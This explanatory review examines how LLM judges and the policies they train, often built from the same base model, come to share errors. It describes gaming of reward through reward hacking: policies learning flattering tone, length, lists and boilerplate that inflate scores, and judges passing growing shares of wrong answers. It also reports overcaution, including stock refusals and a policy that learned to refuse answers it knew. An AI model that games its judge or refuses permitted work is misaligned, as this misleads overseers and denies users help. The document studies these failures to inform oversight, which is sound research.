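# Co-adaptation of judge and policy trained from one base model

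## What the judge and the policy are, and what independence between them means

To train a language model to give better answers, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and they now often use another language model for this. The second model scores each answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They use names such as evaluator, verifier and reward model for the model that scores its answers, and "judge" can mean any of these.

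The judge and the policy very often start as copies of the same pretrained network, and in some systems they are the same network. Co-adaptation is the change each causes in the other over repeated cycles of training. The policy shifts toward answers that the judge scores highly, and if developers also update the judge, it shifts as the policy's answers change. This may make the judge better at scoring answers. It may also leave both prone to the same errors, so that the judge gives high scores to mistakes that training should remove.

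### From a base model to a judge and a policy

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an assistant trained from it continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The assistant, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 405B, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. The difference comes from further training, which usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate well-written examples of questions and answers. The fine-tuned model is the usual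 starting point for the policy.

The judge often starts from the same model as the policy. One kind of judge is a reward model, a language model trained further to output a number for each answer. It learns from preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert notes that developers usually make the reward model by fine-tuning the same instruction-tuned model that they are about to train as the policy. So the judge and policy usually share a base even when people supplied every label. The other kind of judge is an ordinary language model with no special training, which receives the question, the answer and a scoring guide, and writes a verdict. Scores or preferences that come from a model and replace human ones are called AI feedback.

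A round is one cycle of answering, scoring and updating. The current policy receives a batch of prompts and writes several answers to each, and the judge scores them. Software then converts the scores into a form the training algorithm can use. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, turned the best- and worst-scored of four answers into a preference pair. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, and the adjusted policy writes the answers for the next round. Nothing in this cycle checks the judge, so if it scores a wrong answer above a right one, the wrong answer enters the training data as the better of the two.

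### How a score changes the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, the more complicated family of methods in which a model generates answers during training and a reward steers the updates. For each pair, DPO asks how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, compared with a frozen reference copy of the model, and asks the same about the worse answer. It then widens the gap between the two:

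$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how close the policy must stay to the reference. The loss has no term for whether the label on the pair is correct.

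Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning method. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In the usual form, the signal for answer $i$ is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

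If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the algorithm makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and those that scored 0 less likely. If all four score the same, every signal is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Training therefore stalls when the judge starts giving the same score to all of the policy's answers to a prompt, even if each score looks reasonable on its own.

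Developers often add a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. According to Lambert, many recent runs that train models to reason have dropped the penalty, partly because their rewards (such as a checked answer to a mathematics problem) are harder to exploit than a reward model's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the penalty adds up all departures from the reference without distinguishing between them, so a policy can take on a flattering tone that raises its scores while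 barely changing the total.

That flattering tone is a case of reward hacking, which Wang and colleagues describe as optimization that raises the measured reward while lowering the quality developers wanted. Longer answers and agreement with the user are familiar examples, since both tend to please judges whether or not the content is good. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, a policy that hacks its reward may also earn high scores on new prompts, because the scoring itself is flawed.

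Reward hacking can happen with any imperfect judge, but it starts sooner when the judge and the policy share a base model. If the policy makes the same mistakes as its judge, it produces wrong answers that the judge accepts from the first round of training, whereas with an unrelated judge it has to find such answers by trial and error.

### Three ways to arrange the pair

The simplest arrangement is a fixed judge built on the policy's base model. Developers prompt or train the judge once and leave it unchanged while the policy changes. The best-known early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using written principles. The main attraction of a model judge is price. Lambert puts one human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for a label from a strong model. Lambert's rule of thumb, however,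 is that model-made data has little noise but a lot of bias, while human data is noisy but not very biased. Random noise tends to average out over many labels, but buying more labels does not remove a bias they share.

Other developers let one model fill both roles, as Yuan and colleagues did. Human labels are scarce, and a frozen reward model can be no better than the labels it was trained on, so these developers hope that a model that improves at answering will also improve at judging. But no part of the judge then stays fixed, because the same weights produce the answers and the verdicts, and any update meant to improve the answers may also change the verdicts.

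A third option is to keep the judge separate but retrain it as the policy changes. A fixed judge goes out of date because it was trained, or at least tested, on the kind of answers the policy gave at the start, and after some rounds the policy writes differently. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested this option on a model that writes scoring rubrics. Training that model on the current policy's answers brought larger gains than further training on the original policy's answers, which could even make it worse.

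Real systems do not always fit one of these descriptions. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a single set of weights that alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics, while a separate frozen model scores the answers against those rubrics. Only the rubric-writing part of the judge therefore changes with the policy. Updating a judge regularly also does not guarantee that it is useful. In a preliminary run with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues alternated policy training and rubric training on a fixed schedule and measured the share of groups in which every answer got the same score. That share stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. Identical scores can mean that the rubric is too coarse or that the answers have become too similar, and Chen and colleagues designed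 their method largely to distinguish these cases.

### Why independence is not accuracy

Independence is how little the judge's chance of error depends on whether the policy's answer is wrong. A fully independent judge is just as likely to be wrong about the policy's wrong answers as about its right ones, but a judge can be very accurate without being fully independent.

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and two judges pass or fail each one. Each judge makes 100 errors. Judge A errs on 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Judge B errs on 2.5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

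| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, of 800 | 80 (10%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| Wrong answers passed, of 200 | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Answers passed in all | 740 | 860 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 9.3% |

Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two judges, but a developer who trains on the answers Judge B passes trains on four times as many mistakes as one who uses the other judge. Each of these mistakes is a shared error, meaning that the policy makes it and the judge fails to mark it down.

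*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard names for these quantities. A judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. The paper also defines verifier gain, which measures what the judge contributes as a filter. It is the proportion of passed answers that are right minus the proportion of all answers that are right. In the example, 80% of all answers are right, so Judge A's gain is about 17 percentage points and Judge B's is about 11.

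Uneven errors like these are common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable verifiers, cites a language-model judge that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a reward model with the opposite tendency, AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, on tests where the wrong answers were artificial corruptions. Neither is independent by the strict definition. The direction of the errors matters a great deal for training, however, because passing a wrong answer teaches the policy to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one wastes a good example.

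A judge's errors can be lopsided without any bias toward related models. The judge may be lenient with every model, or the questions may be too hard for both the policy and the judge. Testing for that bias requires comparing how the judge treats wrong answers from related and unrelated models. Lu and colleagues did this with 37 models. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges, but they passed a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. This pattern is related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own or a related model's output higher than its quality warrants.

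### How much error is shared, and whether the share grows

How much error the judge and the policy share before training starts is a separate question from whether that shared error grows over the rounds. The starting level depends on their common base and on how hard the task is. A judge might begin with a high rate of shared error that never rises, or begin nearly independent and lose its independence by the fifth round. Evidence on the starting level, such as the comparison of model families by Lu and colleagues, therefore does not settle whether shared error grows.

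Wang and colleagues argue, as part of a hypothesis about reward hacking in general, that a judge and a policy that keep adapting to each other can develop shared blind spots unless outside information constrains them. If they do, the judge should pass a rising share of the policy's wrong answers, a prediction that one can test.

The judge's accuracy could easily stay the same during such a rise. Suppose Judge B stays in use while the policy improves, until only 100 of the policy's 1,000 answers are wrong. If the judge still passes 80 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones, it still makes 100 errors and is still 90% accurate. But it now passes 80% of the wrong answers, up from 40%, and its gain as a filter has fallen from about 11 points to less than 2.

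The main measurement is therefore the share of the current policy's wrong answers that the judge passes, measured again in each round. For a judge that only ranks answers, the equivalent is how often it puts a wrong answer above a right one when the current policy wrote both. Identifying the wrong answers requires outside evidence, meaning information about quality that neither the judge nor the policy produced, such as an answer key, the results of a program's tests, or a ranking by people. A second model from the same base is not a suitable source, because it may miss the same mistakes. The sample must also contain enough wrong answers. With 200 of them, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, and the margin tends to widen as the policy improves and makes fewer mistakes.

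Even if the related judge passes a growing share of wrong answers, the reason may be that the mistakes that survive training are the hard ones to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. This could be a blind spot for its own work, but GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's answers, so some of those errors were evidently hard for any judge to see. Separating the two explanations requires an unrelated judge that scores the same wrong answers as the related judge in every round. If its pass rate climbs as fast as the related judge's, difficulty is the likelier cause.

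When the judge also changes, it helps to save a copy of both models after each round and score every policy's answers with every judge. Comparing one judge's scores across policies shows the effect of changes in the policy, while differences between judges' scores for the same answers show whether the judge's standards have changed. Outside evidence can then be used to determine whether a change in standards was an improvement or judge drift, meaning a change that better judgment does not explain.

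A fixed test of judging ability cannot by itself show whether a judge has become better at catching the policy's newest mistakes. *J-Zero* (2026) is a system with a model that sets tasks, a model that solves them, and a judge that is retrained to suit the latest solver. Over the rounds, the judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain in ordinary conversation. This is good evidence that the updates did not damage its general judgment. But RM-Bench uses the same answers every round, while the solver's answers change, so the judge could improve on the test while accepting either more or fewer of the solver's newest mistakes.

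## AI feedback from a fixed judge built on the same base model

AI feedback at first replaced human labels only for harmlessness. Anthropic's earlier assistants often answered sensitive questions with stock refusals because the people who labelled their answers had rewarded evasion. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain its objections. A language model labelled answers for harmlessness by following a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

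### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone, so it often goes along with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model generated the rest. After each answer, the researchers told the assistant to criticize the answer according to a principle picked at random from a set of 16, and then to rewrite it. In one example, the assistant names an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and then writes a new answer advising against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting.

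The researchers then created the starting policy by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary prompts. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, asking for a rewrite without criticism worked almost as well.

The second stage built the judge. The policy wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Bai and colleagues then gave a "feedback model" both answers and a multiple-choice question, based on one of the principles, about which was less harmful. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label, so a pair could be labeled 70% to 30% instead of having one answer simply marked as less harmful. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train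 the policy to score well with the preference model, which did not change during the run.

All of these models came from one series of Anthropic's pretrained language models, and nothing in the set-up made the judge's errors independent of the policy's. Bai and colleagues call the feedback model "independent", but mean only that it is a separate model. It was usually a pretrained model with no further training. In a version that reasoned step by step before choosing, it was the helpful assistant, whose rewritten answers the policy had already been trained on.

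The experiment still relied on human judgment in several places. The preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness as well as 182,831 model-made comparisons of harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, and crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation. The crowdworkers judged the models trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels for harmlessness, but the experiment did not test a system trained without any human labels.

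When trained too long, the policy became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Bai and colleagues attributed this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 when making labels. In the version with step-by-step reasoning, they also kept every label between 40% and 60%, because very confident labels had led to more extreme answers. These changes all improved the judge before training began. They proposed that future work update the preference model during training, using new AI feedback on the policy's latest answers.

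### When the judge is no stronger than the policy

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared AI labels with human labels for the same quality, which Constitutional AI had not done. In their main experiments, the policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model and the labeller was the largest. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The two trained policies tied when compared directly.

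Lee and colleagues then swapped in a labeller of the same size as the policy. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But the small labeller was a much worse judge, agreeing with human preferences on summaries 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest model. Its lower accuracy made little difference to the policy, possibly because many of its extra mistakes were random and partly cancelled out over the training set.

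A further test, on helpful conversation, used exactly the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as both the judge and the starting policy. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was its average rating, weighted by the probability it gave each number. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve using its own feedback, at least over one training run. But a win rate measures average quality, so it can rise even if the judge passes a growing share of the mistakes that remain.

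Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned how much of the benefit of AI feedback comes from the feedback itself. They noted that many open models learned first from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences supplied by GPT-4, a stronger model. They reproduced this recipe on several base models, using DPO for the second step. For most of the models, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate on a standard instruction-following test by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 or Claude, without any preference training, did as well or better. When the stronger model both wrote the example answers and judged, the feedback step added little or nothing.

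Sharma and colleagues argue that a judge can only choose among the answers it receives. If the policy's answers mostly fall around the 40th percentile of quality and a stronger model's around the 80th, ranking the policy's answers helps less than copying the stronger model's. This could partly explain Lee and colleagues' result on summaries, because the demonstrations were Reddit summaries, and evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to those 79% of the time. It doesn't easily explain the 66% on helpful conversation, where the judge was no stronger than the policy. The two studies also measured success differently. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as judge in training and in the final test, which should have favoured AI feedback, but AI feedback still showed little advantage.

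### Overoptimization against a fixed judge

A fixed judge cannot drift, because it applies the same standard throughout training. But the policy can still learn where the judge is wrong.

The classic measurements come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more labels than people could affordably supply, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a policy against a small model while tracking the gold model's scores for the policy's answers. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

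They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much real quality the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement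 learning.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so their errors lowered the gold score less. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, despite their difference in size. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

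All the models in these experiments, including the gold model, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Every judge was therefore related to the policy, and without an unrelated judge for comparison, the curve does not show how much of the decline came from that relationship. If the gold model failed to detect some of the same flaws as the small reward models, the gold score would not have reflected them, so the true decline may have been larger.

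Later studies found that the problem extends beyond separate reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

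$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Letting the policy move further therefore stops helping once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, and extra data raises that limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The theory assumes that labels are either correct or wrong at random. A same-base judge that consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer breaks this assumption, and more of its labels would only teach the preference more precisely.

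### Score inflation without weight updates

A judge's scores can diverge from quality even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three human readers, using the same scoring guide, rated each version without seeing the others. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last rewrite. Both kept improving only in the grammar and punctuation category.

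Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge were prone to the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but their controls show that identical weights alone were not enough to inflate the scores. A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the history of drafts and comments gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, so the shared history mattered a great deal. The experiment never paired an author with a judge from another model, so it cannot show whether identical weights were necessary. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect, and human ratings of its essays were rising again by the end.

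More recent work found a similar failure in software that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the optimizer changed the instructions so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of words that the judge scored highly, which raised the score without adding any content. The developers had tuned that judge until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases on a small sample, but it matched them in only 51.9% of cases on the full set of 54 code repositories.

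### What a policy learns from a frozen judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) directly measured how the share of wrong answers that a frozen judge accepts changes during training. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward was a judge's confidence that an answer was correct, computed without access to the answer key. In one pairing, the policy and judge were both made from the same base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The policy's accuracy on new problems started at 61%. The table shows this pairing first, followed by the same policy under other judges.

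| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (same base) | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 91% | 44% |

The same-base judge ended up accepting nearly every mistake, including simple slips. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly found 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The training method itself could work, since a control run that used the answer key as the reward raised the policy's accuracy by about 5 points.

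But the unrelated Llama judge began with nearly the same error rate as the same-base judge and did almost as badly. It took about 34 steps to start accepting 30% of the kind of mistakes it had once rejected, compared with 17 for the same-base judge. With a smaller policy, however, an unrelated judge from the OLMo-2 family failed as fast as the Qwen judge of similar size. Across the experiments, the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones tracked the final damage better than the gap in ability between judge and policy. In Wang's experiments, at least, a policy could exploit a judge built on a different base, and a stronger related judge was safer than a weak unrelated one.

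How far a judge's mistakes spread depends on the kind of mistake. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with different judges. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly memorized it for that question alone. Rejecting right answers did more harm when the rejections were concentrated on one kind of question. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had never seen in training, the trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. The model still had most of this knowledge, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

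Under a more lenient judge, changing those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%, so the verdicts themselves caused the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because judges from different developers rejected many of the same answers. Rejecting right answers can therefore do more harm than losing some good training examples. Yue and Vance also found that preferences about form, such as a preference for long answers, carried over to new questions. This may help explain why mistakes spread so widely in Wang's experiments. A fluent, confident layout works for any mathematics problem, while a wrong fact helps with only one question. Unlike Wang, Yue and Vance used a KL penalty, which kept their policies close to where they started.

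### How co-adaptation returns across model generations

A judge that stays fixed during one training run can still change from one run to the next. Suppose a developer trains a policy against a fixed judge that overrates confident summaries, and the policy learns to end every answer with one. The developer then uses this policy as the judge for the next model. If the new judge gives higher scores to answers like its own, as models often do, it may reward confident summaries even more than the old judge did. The judge and policy can therefore adapt to each other across runs, though more slowly than when both change during the same run.

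Preferences can pass from one generation of models to the next through weights, when developers make the new judge by training the old policy further. They can also pass through data, when the old policy's answers or verdicts become training examples for the new judge. Pretraining a new base model from scratch prevents transfer through weights but not necessarily through data.

Replacing the judge between runs can also help, provided that the new judge brings new information. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if developers divide training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and distances add up, each stage contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, for a total of

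$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term, $\beta d \log k$, is the benefit of starting each stage with a reward model suited to the current policy. But the calculation assumes fresh human feedback for each new reward model. If a new judge has the same blind spots that the last policy learned to exploit, the next stage starts with a policy that already exploits them, and the formula overestimates the benefit.

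*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining of the reward model in simulation, again with a gold model as the standard. Overoptimization decreased as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the gains began to level off after three iterations. Restarting the policy from its original base each time was the most robust choice, though it reduced flexibility. These results support retraining the judge when a stable outside standard is used to correct it. They provide little evidence about a line of models in which each judge learns mainly from its predecessor, because errors they share would go uncorrected.

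Such inheritance has had more opportunity to occur as the use of AI feedback has grown. According to Lambert, developers have extended the use of model judges from preference labels to large-scale evaluation and to rewards based on scoring guides, in subjects where no program can check the answer. This does not show which judge trained any particular commercial model. To assess the risk for one line of models, an outsider would need to know which base model each judge came from, whether earlier policies had supplied its weights or training labels, and what human or test-based evidence the developer had used to check the judge between generations.

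## Errors the judge and the policy share from the start

A common base model matters for judging only if it leaves the judge and the policy with the same mistakes, and it probably does. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, and the training that later turns it into a judge or a policy is short by comparison. If the pretraining documents gave the wrong year for a treaty, the policy will probably state that year and the judge will probably accept it. Further training on other subjects is unlikely to correct the date in either model.

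The judge and the policy don't share every mistake. A policy picks its words partly at random, so it may drop a minus sign on one attempt and keep it on the next. A judge from the same base can often catch this kind of error because it has learned the right method. It is more likely to miss mistakes the policy makes every time.

Pretraining also affects judgments of quality. A reward model learns from a limited number of preference pairs, and many scoring rules fit those pairs equally well. If people tended to prefer answers that were both clear and neatly formatted, the reward model might learn to reward clarity, formatting or some mixture. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. What the base model already represents well influences which rule the reward model learns, so two reward models from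 one base tend to learn similar rules.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

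The differences appeared when the reward models had to choose among summaries. A policy wrote 64 summaries of each post, one reward model picked the best, and the others scored its pick. The table gives the average scores and how often two reward models picked the same summary.

| Size of reward model | Score from the model that picked | Score from others, same pretraining | Score from others, different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
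|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

Reward models with the same pretraining agreed far more often, and they also gave the chosen summary a higher score than the others did. A simple model of the scores helps explain why. Suppose that reward model $m$, built on pretraining run $p$, scores answer $y$ as

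$$r_m(y) = q(y) + b_p(y) + e_m(y)$$

where $q$ is the part that all the reward models agree on, $b_p$ is an error that comes from the pretraining run, and $e_m$ is an error that comes from fine-tuning. Picking the highest of 64 scores favours good summaries, but it also favours summaries for which the two errors happen to be positive. A second reward model from the same pretraining run has the same $b_p$, so it repeats that part of the overestimate. A reward model from another run has a different $b_p$, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

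Under this model, the differences between the score columns roughly measure each error. At 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning adds about 0.25 to the overestimate and pretraining about 0.28. Pretraining adds more at all three sizes, though on a second task, helpful conversation, fine-tuning added more at 3 billion parameters. The overestimate from pretraining also grew as the selection became stricter, and was 0.09 with two summaries to choose from instead of 64. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further than picking the best of 64 answers does, so it has more opportunity to exploit such errors.

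A common remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, in the hope that their errors cancel out. Some methods take their reward from several policies instead and rely on the same cancellation. Five reward models from one pretraining run share the pretraining error $b_p$, so averaging them removes only the fine-tuning errors. In the test with 64 summaries, a larger reward model preferred a single 3-billion-parameter model's picks to the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with five different pretraining runs.

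Even the reward models in the more varied ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensemble to train policies, summaries doubled in length. On helpful conversation, about half of the answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. All five reward models had learned from the same preference data, and all rewarded longer summaries and lists. In the equation above, such errors are part of $q$, so comparing the reward models with one another cannot reveal them.

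The evaluation had a related problem because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. A prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen those data detected more reward hacking. This strengthens the suspicion that the gold model of Gao and colleagues understated the damage, since it came from the same series as the reward models it checked.

These results concern errors that judges share with one another. The policies, a public T5 model and a small PaLM 2 model, did not come from the reward models' pretraining runs, so the experiment did not measure whether a judge overlooks the mistakes of a policy trained from the same base model.

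### Measuring how similar two models' mistakes are

For models whose history is unknown, researchers can compare answers instead. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses multiple-choice questions and starts from the probability that two models would choose the same option, averaged over all questions:

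$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the probabilities that the two models give to an option. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has $k$ options, this is

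$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term covers agreement on the right option and the second covers agreement by chance on the same wrong one. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. Independent models would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

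Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects, and the researchers calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice versions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this correlation, since accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble strong judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

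In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order. An inflated mark can come from accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones, and the correlations do not distinguish between these causes.

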